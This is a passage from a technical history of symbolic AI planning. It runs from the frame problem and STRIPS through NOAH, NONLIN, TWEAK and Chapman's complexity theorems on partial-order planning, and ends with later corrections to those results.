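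General axioms can reduce the number of axioms needed. For the institute's robot, a cart with a television camera and a bumper, Green wrote a single axiom stating that when the robot pushes one object, all the others stay where they are. The axiom is sometimes false, because the pushed object may hit another one. Green's answer was to use feedback. The robot would push the object, back up, look at where the object had ended up and make a new plan if necessary. With feedback, the axioms could be simpler and less accurate, which shortened the proofs.

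Frame axioms also take time to use. If B is clear at the start and the fiftieth action in a plan requires it to be clear, the program must prove that B stays clear through each of the first 49 actions. This takes 49 inferences, even if none of those actions involves B. The program must do the same for every other fact the fiftieth action depends on.

### Reiter's successor-state axioms

Reiter (1991), in *The frame problem in the situation calculus*, offered a way to reduce the number of axioms. A successor-state axiom covers everything that can happen to one kind of fact. It has the following form:

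*The fact holds after an action if and only if the action makes it true, or it already held and the action does not make it false.*

The axiom for clear blocks is that block x is clear after an action if and only if the action removes a block from the top of x, or x was already clear and the action puts nothing on it. When C moves from A to the table, A becomes clear by the first condition and B stays clear by the second. This axiom replaces both the effect axioms and the frame axioms for whether a block is clear.

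The robot with 50 kinds of action and 200 kinds of fact now needs 200 successor-state axioms and 50 precondition axioms, a total of 250 instead of more than 20,000. The program must also treat actions with different names as different actions, which it can do by comparing the names.

The axioms are correct only if the user has listed every way each fact can change. Reiter's subtitle describes the method as "a simple solution (sometimes)", and its basic form requires actions with definite outcomes and no indirect effects. For example, if moving a tray also moves the cup on it, the axiom for the cup's position has to mention the tray.

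Successor-state axioms do not shorten the proofs in the same way. Thielscher (1998), in *Towards State Update Axioms*, calls them an optimal solution to the frame problem, but only in terms of representation. To show that B is clear before the fiftieth action, a program still has to apply the axiom 49 times. Thielscher proposed axioms that describe how an action changes the state as a whole, so unchanged facts carry over together. The STRIPS planner did something similar in 1971 by keeping every fact that an action did not delete.

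### Searches that may never end

Even without the frame problem, a theorem prover has to find the right actions. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no algorithm can decide, for every formula of first-order logic, whether it is provable. First-order logic is only semidecidable, so a resolution search eventually finds a proof if one exists but may otherwise run forever.

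Suppose a robot can push an object along an endless row of numbered positions, always to the next lower number. The goal is to have the object at position 0, but the object is in a cupboard and no action gets it out. Working backward, the program derives that the object can reach 0 if it can reach 1, can reach 1 if it can reach 2, and so on. Each step produces a new clause and none leads to a contradiction, so the search never ends, even though a person can see at once that there is no plan.

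Green's *Theorem-Proving by Resolution as a Basis for Question-Answering Systems* distinguishes two replies that QA3 gave when it could neither prove nor disprove a formula. "Insufficient information" meant that it had tried every possible inference, so no proof existed. "No proof found" meant that it had reached its limit on time or space. The user could then raise the limit and continue the search, without knowing whether a proof existed.

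A search can run forever even when the planning problem has only a few states. Three blocks have 13 arrangements, and a planner that remembers which ones it has visited will eventually run out of new ones. In the situation calculus, moving C to the table and back onto A gives a situation with a new name, although the blocks are where they started. Repeating these moves produces infinitely many names. Chapman's theorems later addressed the separate question of whether planning itself is undecidable.

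Green did not think undecidability mattered much in practice, because for a user, a procedure that is certain to stop but takes an enormous amount of time is no better than one that never stops. How quickly a program could find useful proofs mattered more, and the main obstacle to finding them quickly was the number of clauses.

If every pair of clauses produced one new clause, ten clauses would become 55 after one round, 1,495 after two and about 1.1 million after three. Most pairs do not match, and QA3 limited the number of new clauses further. It mainly considered pairs with at least one clause descended from the negated goal, and it tried short clauses first. It also deleted any clause that was a special case of another, which removed 73 of the 98 clauses in the Tower of Hanoi problem. These strategies preserved completeness, so QA3 could still find any proof that existed, given enough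 time and space.

Checking for special cases also took work, because the program had to compare clauses with one another. The monkey and bananas problem required 179 comparisons. Green also had QA3 write a short list-sorting program by proving that every list has a sorted version. The proof generated 286 clauses, about ten times as many as the monkey problem, and required 19,059 comparisons, more than a hundred times as many.

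Green acknowledged that too many possibly relevant facts overwhelmed QA3. It could solve the easier problems that the General Problem Solver had solved, but it did worse on some of the hardest. The General Problem Solver solved the four-disk Tower of Hanoi without considering any wrong positions when it had a well-chosen list of differences to guide it. QA3 had no such guidance built in, and Green suggested adding it to a resolution program.

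## STRIPS and the planners built on it, 1971 to 1984

Green's QA3 used a single theorem prover both to work out what was true in a situation and to search for actions. Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson, who worked at the same institute, separated the two jobs in STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971). STRIPS uses logic only for questions about one state at a time, such as whether the goal holds there or whether an action is possible. A separate search, modelled on the General Problem Solver, moves from state to state.

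Fikes and Nilsson built STRIPS for the Stanford Research Institute's robot, a cart about the size of a small refrigerator that rolled between rooms and pushed large boxes around. Its camera shook so much when it moved that the team called it Shakey. In *STRIPS, a retrospective*, Fikes and Nilsson (1993) recall that Green's work had drawn their attention to the frame problem. They had no general theory and needed a planner that worked, so they looked for an "ad hoc" way to describe actions.

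### Add lists and delete lists

A state in STRIPS is a set of logical formulas with no situation terms. The fact that box 2 is at place c is simply AT(BOX2, c). A STRIPS operator describes an action by its precondition, the facts it deletes and the facts it adds. For example, this is the operator for pushing object k from place m to place n:

- Precondition: the robot is at m, and k is at m.
- Delete list: the robot is at m; k is at m.
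- Add list: the robot is at n; k is at n.

To apply the operator, the program removes the facts on the delete list from the state and adds the facts on the add list. All other facts stay in the state because, under the "STRIPS assumption", an action changes only the facts on its two lists. This assumption replaces the frame axioms, so the program needs no inferences to keep the unchanged facts.

Fikes and Nilsson expected that describing a robot's world would take hundreds of formulas, most of them about walls, doors and rooms that never change. Copying them all for every new state would have wasted memory, so STRIPS stored each formula once and kept, for each state, a short list of the formulas removed from the initial state and those added to it.

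If two boxes stand at adjacent places, the theorem prover can derive that they are next to each other. STRIPS recorded which basic facts each derived fact depended on, and stopped using the derived fact once any of them was deleted. The operator for pushing a box therefore had to delete only the box's old position.

### How STRIPS finds a plan

Fikes and Nilsson trace the search on a small task. The robot is at a, BOX1 at b, BOX2 at c and BOX3 at d. The goal is to have all three boxes in the same place, which can be anywhere. The robot can push a box or go from one place to another.

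1. The theorem prover tries to prove the goal in the initial state and fails. One of its unfinished proofs uses the fact that BOX1 is at b, and would succeed if BOX2 and BOX3 were at b too.
2. The program looks for an operator whose add list would let that proof continue. Pushing BOX2 to b would do so. The precondition of the push, that the robot and BOX2 are in the same place, becomes a new goal.
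3. The theorem prover tries to prove the new goal in the initial state. BOX2 is at c, so the proof lacks only the fact that the robot is at c. Going to c would supply it, and the robot can do that from a.
4. The program applies both operators to its description of the state. The robot, BOX1 and BOX2 are now at b.
5. The program returns to the original goal. Only BOX3 is out of place, and the same reasoning sends the robot to d to push BOX3 to b.

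The plan has four steps. Green's program had solved only a simpler version of the task, which needed two.

This is means-ends analysis, with an unfinished proof as the difference between the current state and the goal. Users of the General Problem Solver had to supply a table showing which operations reduced which differences, but STRIPS could derive this from the add lists. Because some proof attempts would never end, STRIPS gave each one a fixed amount of effort and then treated whatever was unfinished as the difference.

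The program could also have gathered the boxes at c or d. It kept such alternatives as separate branches of its search and chose between branches using a score based on factors such as the number and complexity of the remaining goals.

Fikes and Nilsson then tested STRIPS on three tasks in a world of four rooms and a corridor, which they described in about thirty formulas.

| Task | Steps in plan | Nodes in search tree | Total time (seconds) | Time spent proving theorems (seconds) |
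|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on a light switch | 6 | 21 | 113.1 | 83.0 |
| Push three boxes together | 4 | 9 | 66.0 | 49.6 |
| Go to a place in another room | 5 | 12 | 123.0 | 104.9 |

The program searched little beyond what the plan needed, and every operator it applied while searching ended up in the plan. It spent between 73% and 85% of its time proving theorems, even though each proof now concerned only one state. Fikes and Nilsson attached little importance to the times, since most of the program ran as slow interpreted code. The tasks were also very short, so they are weak evidence of how the search would grow on longer ones.

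### Carrying out the plan

When Shakey followed a plan, the result often differed from what the planner had predicted, so Fikes and Nilsson added a monitor. It worked out in advance which facts had to be true before each step for the rest of the plan to succeed. After each action, the monitor checked whether the goal already held. If not, it checked the steps from last to first until it found one from which the rest of the plan could succeed.

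In the three-box plan, suppose the robot is at b with the first two boxes and fails to set off for d. The conditions for that step still hold, so the monitor repeats it. If somebody has meanwhile carried BOX3 to b, the goal is already met and the robot stops. The monitor called for a new plan only when no part of the old one would work, because Fikes and Nilsson assumed that planning again would take a lot of computation. They also assumed that the robot's sensors were right.

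### Goals that interfere with each other

In the light-switch task, the switch is high on a wall and the robot has to stand on a box to reach it. (This was an exercise for the planner only, as the real Shakey could not climb.) The program's plan was to go to a box, climb onto it, climb off, push it to the switch, climb on again and turn on the light. The first climb was useless. The robot needed to be on a box and the box needed to be beside the switch, but the robot could push a box only from the floor, so after climbing on first it had to climb off again to move the box.

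A planner can avoid wasted work by pursuing its goals in a better order. *Planning and Problem Solving* (Cohen, 1982) gives the example of someone who has to paint a ladder and a ceiling. Painting the ladder first makes it impossible to stand on, so the ceiling has to come first. HACKER, which Gerald Sussman described in 1973, started from the assumption that its goals could be achieved in any order, and rearranged the steps if they conflicted. The assumption was a reasonable starting point, since even ten steps have 3,628,800 possible orders.

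For some problems, however, no order of the goals works. The standard example is the Sussman anomaly, a three-block problem where C starts on A and the goals are to have A on B and B on C.

If the planner works first on the goal of having A on B, it moves C to the table and puts A on B. To put B on C, it must then take A off B, which undoes the first goal.

If the planner starts with the goal of putting B on C instead, it can achieve it in one move because C is clear. But C is still on A, so A now has two blocks on top of it. To free A, the planner must take B off C, which undoes the goal it has just achieved.

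A planner that refuses to undo a finished goal gets stuck whichever goal it starts with. One that undoes goals and later restores them can reach the right arrangement, but it takes five moves if it starts with A on B, or seven if it starts with B on C. The shortest plan takes three moves, putting C on the table, B on C, and then A on B. The first and last moves serve the goal of having A on B and the middle one serves the goal of having B on C, so a planner that has to finish one goal before it begins the next can't find this plan.

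### The Lighthill report

In 1973 the British mathematician James Lighthill reviewed artificial intelligence for the Science Research Council, which funded much of the country's research. He named the combinatorial explosion as a general reason why results had fallen short of expectations, and thought that programs did well mainly where people had supplied detailed knowledge of a narrow subject. Planning researchers already knew about the explosion, and Fikes and Nilsson had warned in 1971 that the "combinatorics of search" would defeat their planner on problems too far beyond those it could solve. Lighthill also divided the field into automation, the study of the brain, and robot-building as a bridge between them. John McCarthy objected in a review published in 1974 that this left out the study of problem solving in its own right.

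### Planning at levels of abstraction

Earl Sacerdoti, a member of the Shakey team, extended STRIPS in 1974 to reduce search. His program, ABSTRIPS, first made a plan using only the most important preconditions, then added the less important ones and the steps they required. Cohen explains that a precondition counted as a detail if the program could find a way to achieve it after dealing with the more important ones. If you want to buy a piano, for example, you can leave planning the drive to the shop until you know that you can find a piano and get the money.

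For example, Shakey's full plan for reaching another room is to go to the first door, go through it, go to the second door, go through that, and go to the destination. If the planner at first ignores the requirement that the robot be next to a door before going through it, the plan has only three steps: go through the first door, go through the second, and go to the destination. When the planner restores the requirement, it adds a step to go to each door before going through it.

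Planning an outline first can greatly reduce the search. With three options at each step, there are 531,441 sequences of twelve steps. If the planner first finds an outline of four steps, it has at most 81 possibilities to consider. Filling the four gaps with two steps each adds nine possibilities per gap, for a total of at most 117.

That calculation requires the gaps to be independent. If filling one gap undoes something that another relies on, the planner has to revise earlier work and may have to throw away the outline. *An analysis of ABSTRIPS* reconstructs Sacerdoti's method and finds that it relies on this independence without checking for it. Where the details interact, the abstraction can make the planner slower. ABSTRIPS therefore reduced the search on suitable problems but did not remove the difficulty behind the Sussman anomaly.

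### Leaving steps unordered

Sacerdoti's next program, NOAH, addressed that difficulty. In *The Nonlinear Nature of Plans*, Sacerdoti (1975) pointed out that a plan need not be a sequence, even though people carry it out one step at a time. In a partial-order plan, steps are ordered only where necessary. NOAH does not order its goals until there is a reason to.

This also changed what a planner searches. As Hendler, Tate and Drummond (1990) explain in *AI Planning*, most planners before 1975 searched through states of the world, and most later ones searched through unfinished plans. In the later planners, a move in the search might add a step, replace a step with more detailed ones, or put two steps in order.

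NOAH's basic cycle was to expand part of the plan into more detail, look for conflicts between the new steps and the others, and correct them by adding order. On the Sussman anomaly, the method goes as follows:

1. The plan starts with two unordered goals, A on B and B on C.
2. Each goal expands into a move and its preconditions. Putting A on B requires A and B to be clear. Putting B on C requires B and C to be clear.
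3. Once A is on B, B is no longer clear, but B has to be clear for the move onto C. The planner therefore orders B's move before A's.
4. A is not clear, because C is on it. The planner adds a step that moves C to the table, which must come before A's move and requires C to be clear.
5. Once B is on C, C is no longer clear. The planner therefore orders C's move before B's.

The three moves now have only one possible order, which is the best plan. The planner has not tried and rejected any other.

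A partial-order plan can leave steps unordered where they don't conflict, so it can represent many sequences. For example, one arm could build two separate towers of five moves each in 252 different orders, and a partial-order planner represents all of them with one plan. A planner that searches through sequences may examine many of these orders before detecting that an unrelated part of the plan cannot work.

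Sacerdoti developed NOAH for a system meant to guide an apprentice mechanic through jobs such as assembling an air compressor. The levels of detail were useful there too. *Project Planning Using a Hierarchic Non-Linear Planner* (Tate, 1976) describes how the system gave the apprentice a broad instruction first and broke it down further only if the apprentice could not carry it out.

### What NOAH could not undo

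Leaving steps unordered postpones choices, but a planner may still have to choose between ways of ordering conflicting steps or between methods of achieving a goal. NOAH made each choice once and kept no record of the alternatives, so it could not backtrack, that is, return to an earlier choice and try another option. Tate (1977), in *Generating Project Networks*, reported that NOAH therefore could not solve some simple block-pushing tasks.

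Austin Tate's planner, NONLIN, saved the alternatives to the choices it made and recorded why each step was in the plan. If one step makes a fact true and a later step needs it, the fact has to stay true between them, so any other step that would make it false must come before the first step or after the second. NONLIN tried one of these orderings and saved the other.

The record of purposes also showed which effects didn't matter. Suppose a robot fetches a hammer from a shelf, leaving the shelf empty. A later step may need the hammer, but nothing in the plan needs the shelf to be empty. NOAH protected all the effects of a step that served a later one, so it could fail to find an order for the steps when one existed. NONLIN protected only the effects that the plan used.

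NONLIN took 7.3 seconds on a blocks problem in which A started on B and the goals were again to have A on B and B on C. The first goal was already true, but the program had to undo it to move B, and it found the three-move plan. It took 20 seconds to produce a network of 22 jobs for building a house. That task was easier than its size suggests because no job undid another's work and each could be done in only one way, so the program mainly had to put the jobs in order.

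Tate let users reduce the number of choices further by marking, in NONLIN's input language, which conditions a task was responsible for achieving and which it left to others. A carpet layer, for example, has to get the carpet to the site but relies on somebody else to put the floorboards in place. The planner added new steps only for the first kind of condition and searched the rest of the plan for steps that achieved the second. Some of NONLIN's efficiency therefore came from information that users supplied about each task.

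Backtracking made more problems solvable, but it could be slow. Tate expected the first choices to lead to a solution in most cases and found that the search could become very long when they did not. By the time a bad early choice caused a failure, the program had often made many later choices that depended on it. If there are ten later choices with two options each, a program that always revises its most recent choice first may try all 1,024 combinations before it returns to the bad one.

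By 1984 researchers had applied planners in this family to substantial jobs. Hendler and colleagues' survey lists the overhaul of electricity turbines (NONLIN), mission planning for aircraft carriers (SIPE), operation sequences for the Voyager spacecraft (DEVISER) and naval logistics (NONLIN+). Several of these programs could reject plans that took too long or used too much of a resource.

None of this showed when such a planner would work. Sacerdoti acknowledged that NOAH's basic operations were ad hoc. David Chapman, a student at MIT, tried to copy the program because he needed a planner for a larger project. In *Planning for Conjunctive Goals* (1985), he recounts that after four readings of Sacerdoti's work and three failed attempts, he had "a planner that worked, but no idea why".

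### What add and delete lists cannot express

The planners inherited from STRIPS the assumptions that only one action could happen at a time, that actions took no time, and that nothing changed unless the planned actions changed it. Later programs relaxed some of these assumptions. Fikes and Nilsson eventually called their treatment of the frame problem "vague and flawed", and it could lead to false conclusions. For example, the state might include the formula "box 1 is at b or the light is on", which is true because the box is at b. The robot pushes the box to c, and the program deletes the fact that it is at b. If the longer formula stays in the state, the theorem prover will conclude that the light is on, even if it is off. In 1987, Vladimir Lifschitz worked out the conditions that formulas and operators must meet to prevent such errors.

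The add and delete lists are also fixed, so an operator has the same effects in every state where it applies. Many ordinary actions have conditional effects, which occur only if some fact holds when the action takes place. Carrying a tray to the kitchen, for example, moves whichever cups are on it. With ten cups that may or may not be on the tray, a STRIPS user would need 1,024 versions of the operator, one for each combination. Chapman judged the representation too restrictive to describe most domains.

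He also argued that this restriction made the planners efficient. With fixed lists, a planner can tell whether a step threatens a fact by looking at that step alone. But whether carrying a tray moves a particular cup depends on whether an earlier step put the cup on the tray, and a partial-order plan may not specify which steps come earlier.

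## Chapman's theorems about planning

Once his copy of NOAH worked, Chapman simplified its methods until he could prove when they would work. This produced TWEAK, a planner he described in an MIT report in November 1985 and in a journal article in 1987. He proved that TWEAK finds a plan whenever one exists. He also proved two theorems about undecidability and one about intractability, which Wooldridge and Jennings took to rule out planners in time-constrained systems. *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) called Chapman's perhaps the most important complexity results for planning, because nearly every other planner could express at least as much as TWEAK.

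### The modal truth criterion

TWEAK works on a partial-order plan, which may also leave some objects unspecified. For example, a step might put block B on an object x that the planner has not yet chosen. The planner narrows the plan by adding constraints, which either put one step before another or require two names to stand for the same object or for different ones. A completion of the plan fixes the order of all the steps and the object each name stands for. Chapman calls a fact "necessarily" true at some point in a plan if it is true there in every completion, and "possibly" true if it is true there in at least one.

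A planner needs to know which facts are necessarily true, because a step is safe only if its preconditions hold in every completion. But twenty unordered steps have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders. The modal truth criterion gives the answer without listing them. A fact p is necessarily true at a given point if and only if two conditions hold:

- The initial state, or some step that certainly comes before that point, makes p true. Chapman calls this the establisher.
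- For every step that might come before the point and might make p false (a clobberer), there is a step that certainly comes between the clobberer and the point and makes p true again whenever the clobberer has made it false (a white knight).

*On the nature and role of modal truth criteria in planning* (Kambhampati and Nau, 1996) discusses an example by Mark Drummond that shows why the rule needs white knights. In an everyday version, two chores each begin by switching a lamp off and end by switching it on, and the plan leaves open how the chores overlap. The four steps have six possible orders, and the lamp is on at the end of each because the last step always switches it on.

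The criterion gives the same answer. The step in chore 1 that switches the lamp on is an establisher. The step in chore 2 that switches it off might come later, but chore 2 then switches the lamp on again, and that step is the white knight. Without white knights, the criterion would reject the plan, because after either chore switches the lamp on, the other might still switch it off.

To apply the criterion, TWEAK goes through combinations of an establisher, a clobberer and a white knight. A plan with n steps has about n³ such combinations, or 8,000 for twenty steps, and each takes only a few checks of the constraints, so the running time is polynomial.

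Chapman proves the criterion by constructing completions. If p has no establisher, he puts every step he can after the point and gives each unspecified object a new name, so nothing before the point makes p true. If a clobberer has no white knight, he puts the clobberer before the point, moves as many other steps as possible out of the gap between them, and chooses names so that no step left in the gap makes p true again. If p has an establisher and every clobberer has a white knight, then in any completion some later step restores p each time it becomes false. Since there are finitely many steps, p is true at the point.

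This argument depends on fixed effects, because the program examines possible clobberers one at a time.

### How TWEAK builds a plan

TWEAK uses the criterion as a list of repairs. It picks a goal or precondition that is not yet necessarily true and finds an establisher for it, in the existing plan or by adding a step. It then deals with each clobberer by ordering it after the point where the fact must hold, constraining the names so that it affects a different object, or putting a white knight between the clobberer and that point.

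Adding a constraint to a plan only removes completions, so it never undoes a goal the plan already achieves. Adding a step can undo such a goal and also brings its own preconditions, so TWEAK adds constraints rather than steps when it can.

The table shows how this works on the Sussman anomaly, where C starts on A and the goals are to have A on B and B on C.

| Fact that is not yet necessarily true | Reason | Repair |
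|---|---|---|
| A is on B and B is on C at the end | No establisher for either | Add a move of A onto B and a move of B onto C |
| B is clear when it moves onto C | A's move might come first and cover B | Order A's move after B's |
| A is clear when it moves onto B | C is on A, so there is no establisher | Add a move of C to the table before A's move |
| C is clear when it moves to the table | B's move might come first and cover C | Order B's move after C's |

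TWEAK produces the same three-move plan as NOAH. However, TWEAK derives every repair from the criterion, and because the criterion is necessary and sufficient, the list of repairs is complete.

For this example, Chapman assumed that TWEAK always chose the right repair on the first try. In general, it has to search through alternative repairs. It searches breadth-first, which Chapman thought required too much computation for general use. This method guarantees that any plan TWEAK returns will work, and that TWEAK will find a plan if there is one.

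If there is no plan, TWEAK may run forever, as QA3 could, because each step it adds may need yet another.

Chapman also compared TWEAK with the earlier planners, from HACKER onward. He concluded that they all worked in much the same way despite looking very different, so he did not regard TWEAK's limits as unique to it.

### A Turing machine as a planning problem

Chapman's first undecidability theorem shows that no planner for problems written in TWEAK's language can always stop and report that there is no plan when none exists. He proved it by translating Turing machines into planning problems.

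A Turing machine has a finite number of internal states and a head that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape of squares. Its program is a list of rules, such as "in state 1, on reading 0, write 1, move right and go to state 2". Each rule becomes an action. For this one, the action is as follows:

- Preconditions: the machine is in state 1; the head is at square t; t contains 0; square u is immediately to the right of t.
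- Effects: the machine is in state 2 and no longer in state 1; t contains 1 and no longer contains 0; the head is at u and no longer at t.

The initial state describes the tape and the machine's starting position, and the goal is for the machine to be in its halting state. Any plan that reaches the goal is a step-by-step record of the machine's run, so a plan exists if and only if the machine halts. An algorithm that decided whether a plan exists would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

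Chapman gave two reasons why the theorem is weaker than it looks. One is that the initial state is infinite, because it has to specify which square follows which on an endless tape. No real planner receives an infinite description. Chapman did not know whether planning was still undecidable with a finite initial state. The answer was not obvious, because TWEAK's actions can introduce objects that are not in the initial state.

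Erol, Nau and Subrahmanian (1995) settled the question in *Complexity, decidability and undecidability results for domain-independent planning*. If there are infinitely many names for objects, planning from a finite initial state is still undecidable when actions may delete facts or require facts to be false, but decidable when they may do neither. If the number of names is finite and the language has no functions, planning is always decidable. The undecidability theorem therefore does not apply to a robot that plans with a fixed list of rooms and boxes, although its planning may still take far too long.

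Chapman also cautioned that the plans in the proof are long but not hard to find. Only one rule applies at each step of an ordinary Turing machine's run, so the planner never has to choose or backtrack. If the machine runs for a trillion steps before halting, the plan has a trillion steps. An agent given this plan would still need a trillion steps to carry it out, so the example shows little about how much computation deliberation itself requires.

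### Conditional effects and the intractability theorem

Chapman gives an example from David McAllester that fixed effects cannot describe. In it, a block has room for two others on top. Block D starts empty, and a plan has three unordered moves that put A, B and C on D. Each move requires at least one free place on D.

D has two free places in the initial state, and B's move and C's move each take one. Neither move is a clobberer by itself, so the criterion implies that there is certain to be room for A. But if B and C both go before A, D is full.

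A program could avoid the error by examining every completion, or every set of steps that might act together. Both take exponential time. Twenty steps, for example, have 1,048,576 subsets. Chapman's intractability theorem suggests that no method is much faster in general. He proved that, once actions can have conditional effects, deciding whether a fact is necessarily true after a partial-order plan is at least as hard as deciding whether a formula of propositional logic is valid, meaning true whatever the truth values of its variables.

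His proof translates a formula into a plan. The formula has to be a list of alternatives, such as "p, or q, or neither p nor q". All the variables start out false, as does a fact called "satisfied". The plan has four kinds of step:

- For each variable, a step that makes it true.
- For each alternative in the formula, a test that makes "satisfied" true if that alternative holds at the time, and otherwise does nothing.
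- A step before all the tests that switches on a flag called "checking".
- A step after all the tests that switches the flag off.

The steps for the variables can come anywhere in the plan. If the step for p comes before the tests, p is true during them, and if it comes after them, p is false. The different orders therefore cover every assignment of truth values, and 30 variables have more than a billion assignments.

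The translation would fail if an order of steps made p true halfway through the tests, because some tests would use one value of p and some the other. Chapman avoided this problem by giving each variable's step a conditional effect that makes "satisfied" true if the flag is on. Any order that changes a variable during the tests therefore ends with "satisfied" true and cannot count against the formula.

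"Satisfied" can now end up false only if some assignment makes every alternative false. With the formula above, it is true in every order. Removing the last alternative leaves "p or q", and the fact is then false whenever both variables' steps come after the tests. "Satisfied" is therefore necessarily true at the end if and only if the formula is valid.

Erol and colleagues point out that Chapman proved the problem co-NP-hard, although he called it NP-hard. Validity belongs to co-NP because one assignment that makes a formula false is enough to show quickly that the formula is not valid. The difference hardly matters in practice. A formula is satisfiable exactly when its negation is not valid, so a fast test for validity would also give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Checking such plans is therefore intractable if P ≠ NP.

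The theorem concerns how much work it takes to check an existing plan. It does not cover how long a planner takes to find one.

### Actions that count

Chapman's second undecidability theorem does not require an infinite initial state, but it allows a richer kind of action. He proved it with a two-counter machine, which has a finite program and two counters that each hold a whole number. The program can add one to a counter, subtract one from it, or test whether it is zero.

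Such a machine can double a number, for example, by repeatedly subtracting one from the first counter and adding two to the second until the first is zero. Starting with 3 and 0, it ends with 0 and 6. A two-counter machine can compute anything a Turing machine can, if its input is coded as a suitable number.

The initial state of the planning problem needs only three facts: the machine's state and the numbers in its two counters. Each instruction becomes an action, and the goal is again to reach the halting state. As before, a plan is a record of the machine's run, so no algorithm can decide in every case whether a plan exists.

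The richer actions change a counter. Adding one replaces the current number n with n + 1, so the new fact depends on the old one. With fixed add and delete lists, a user would have to write a separate action for every number.

Chapman described these as actions whose effects are "a function of their input situation", and some researchers took him to mean conditional effects. Erol and colleagues found that the proof relies on functions, such as the one that turns n into n + 1, which give a planner an unlimited supply of new objects. With functions in the language, planning is undecidable even if no action deletes anything and each action has at most one precondition.

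The theorem depends on counters with no upper limit as well as conditional effects, so it does not show that conditional effects alone make planning undecidable. If each counter stops at a million, the machine has about a trillion combinations of counter values for each of its internal states, which is a very large but finite number to search.

### Chapman's three ways out

Chapman saw a dilemma in these results. TWEAK could check its plans quickly if actions had fixed effects, but this restriction made it "almost useless as a real-world planner". He had no fast way to check plans with richer actions. He suggested three responses.

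One option was to hope that the cases that come up in practice would be easy. Chapman doubted they would be, but acknowledged that only experience could show whether they were.

A planner could also give up guaranteed correctness and sometimes produce plans that don't quite work, as several existing planners did. SIPE, for instance, allowed effects that depended on the situation, but handled them incompletely and not always correctly.

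Chapman preferred to give up some generality. He had found an efficient truth criterion for each of several domains he had studied, though the criteria were quite different. He proposed building a planner around patterns that recur in many domains, with a separate criterion for each pattern. He thought a few dozen patterns might cover most domains of interest.

His example was a resource, a quantity that some actions use up and others replenish. To find the least amount sure to be left at some point, a planner starts with an earlier amount, subtracts everything that might have been used since, and adds only what has certainly been replenished.

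In the example with block D, the free places are the resource. There are two at the start, and B and C might each take one before A's turn, so the guaranteed number is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. The planner can therefore detect that there might be no room for A. Moving C's turn after A's would guarantee a place for A but not for C, so the planner has to add a step that takes a block off D. This rule detects the error that the modal truth criterion missed, and applying it takes only polynomial time. But choosing the order of steps so that a resource never runs out is still NP-complete, as Chapman pointed out.

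Chapman also argued that if a planning problem can represent any computation, "the planning problem" is no more a single problem than "the computation problem" is. This is a good argument against expecting one method to be fast on every planning problem. It doesn't settle how well a planner can do on the problems that people or robots face. Similarly, programmers can show that particular programs stop even though the halting problem is undecidable.

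Chapman also doubted that people plan this way. He suspected that they improvise, doing something easy and correcting it when it fails. His later program, Pengi, did almost no planning.

### A mistake about possible truth

Chapman claimed that swapping "necessary" and "possible" throughout the criterion would turn it into a test for facts that are possibly true. Kambhampati and Nau disproved this with a plan that has two unordered steps. Blocks A and B start on the table. One step puts A on B, and the other takes A off B and puts it back on the table.

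By the reversed criterion, A could end up on B, because the step that puts A on B might come last. But in that order the plan begins by taking A off B while A is still on the table. An arm can carry out the steps only in the other order, which leaves A on the table.

The reversed criterion fails because it does not check whether the steps leading up to the fact are possible. For necessary truth, a planner can check this by testing each precondition separately, because if each one holds in every order, they all hold together in every order. Separate tests are not enough for possible truth, since one precondition may hold in one order and another in a different order, with no order in which both hold.

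Nau proved in *On the Complexity of Possible Truth* that deciding possible truth is NP-hard even with fixed effects. For the proof, he constructed a plan with two steps for each variable of a 3-SAT formula, one that makes the variable true and one that makes it false. The later step determines the variable's value. Further steps record which clauses are satisfied. Some workable order of the steps ends with every clause recorded as satisfied if and only if the formula is satisfiable.

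The mistake does not affect TWEAK's correctness, since the planner relies on necessary truth. But it affects anyone who wants to know whether at least one ordering of a plan's steps will succeed. According to Nau, Kambhampati at first expected to base a polynomial-time method for checking this on Chapman's criterion.

Nebel and Bäckström (1994), in *On the Computational Complexity of Temporal Projection, Planning, and Plan Validation*, found a similar contrast between checking a plan and predicting its results. In their example, a robot in a hall has two errands. One is to go to room A, make a phone call and come back, and the other is to go to room B, recharge and come back. If the plan does not order one errand relative to the other, the six steps have 20 possible orders. In 18 of them, a step requires the robot to leave the hall for one room when it is already in the other.

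A program that checks the plan can reject it as soon as it finds that one errand might disrupt the other. This check takes polynomial time when the effects of each step are fixed. Predicting whether the phone call might or must happen is harder if a step that can't be carried out does nothing and the remaining steps continue. The program then has to follow the consequences of every failed step, and Nebel and Bäckström proved that the general problem is NP-hard even with fixed effects.

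Chapman's conditional steps can always be executed, but their effects depend on the situation, so a checker can never reject a plan just because a step's condition fails. Kambhampati and Nau argue that the intractability theorem depends as much on the steps always being executable as on their effects being conditional.

They also found a limit on the polynomial-time result. If a plan contains unspecified objects and there are only finitely many names for them, deciding necessary truth is co-NP-hard even with ordinary actions. Chapman had noticed part of the problem. If only three names are available and the constraints require certain pairs of objects to be different, finding suitable names is the same as colouring a graph with three colours so that no two linked points match, which is NP-complete. With an unlimited supply of names, each object can have its own, which makes the criterion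 quick to check, but the same unlimited supply makes planning undecidable.

### Whether a planner needs the criterion

Chapman's intractability theorem led many researchers to expect that partial-order planners would perform poorly with conditional effects. They reasoned that a planner has to check necessary truth every time it examines an unfinished plan, so each step of its search would become intractable. Kambhampati and Nau reject this argument because a planner does not have to do that check.

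An agent carries out its steps in a single order, so it needs only one completion that works. A planner can pick any completion of its current plan and simulate it from the initial state, tracking which facts hold. This test takes polynomial time even when steps have conditional effects, because the planner has the complete state before each step and can look up which effects occur. If the completion works, the planner can return it, even if other completions of the same plan would fail.

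A planner can also use a stricter rule than the modal truth criterion when it repairs a plan. SNLP, a planner by McAllester and David Rosenblitt, doesn't let a step that might undo a fact come between the step that establishes the fact and the point where the plan needs it. In the example with the lamp, this rule rejects the plan that leaves the two chores free to overlap, so SNLP produces a plan that finishes one chore before starting the other. SNLP can still find a working plan whenever one exists, and it never has to look for white knights.

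Edwin Pednault worked out how to plan with conditional effects in this way. To protect a fact, the planner can add constraints that prevent a harmful conditional effect from occurring. UCPOP, a planner based on this theory, takes only polynomial time on each unfinished plan it examines. Kambhampati and Nau write that the mistaken belief about the criterion had slowed work on planners with richer actions.

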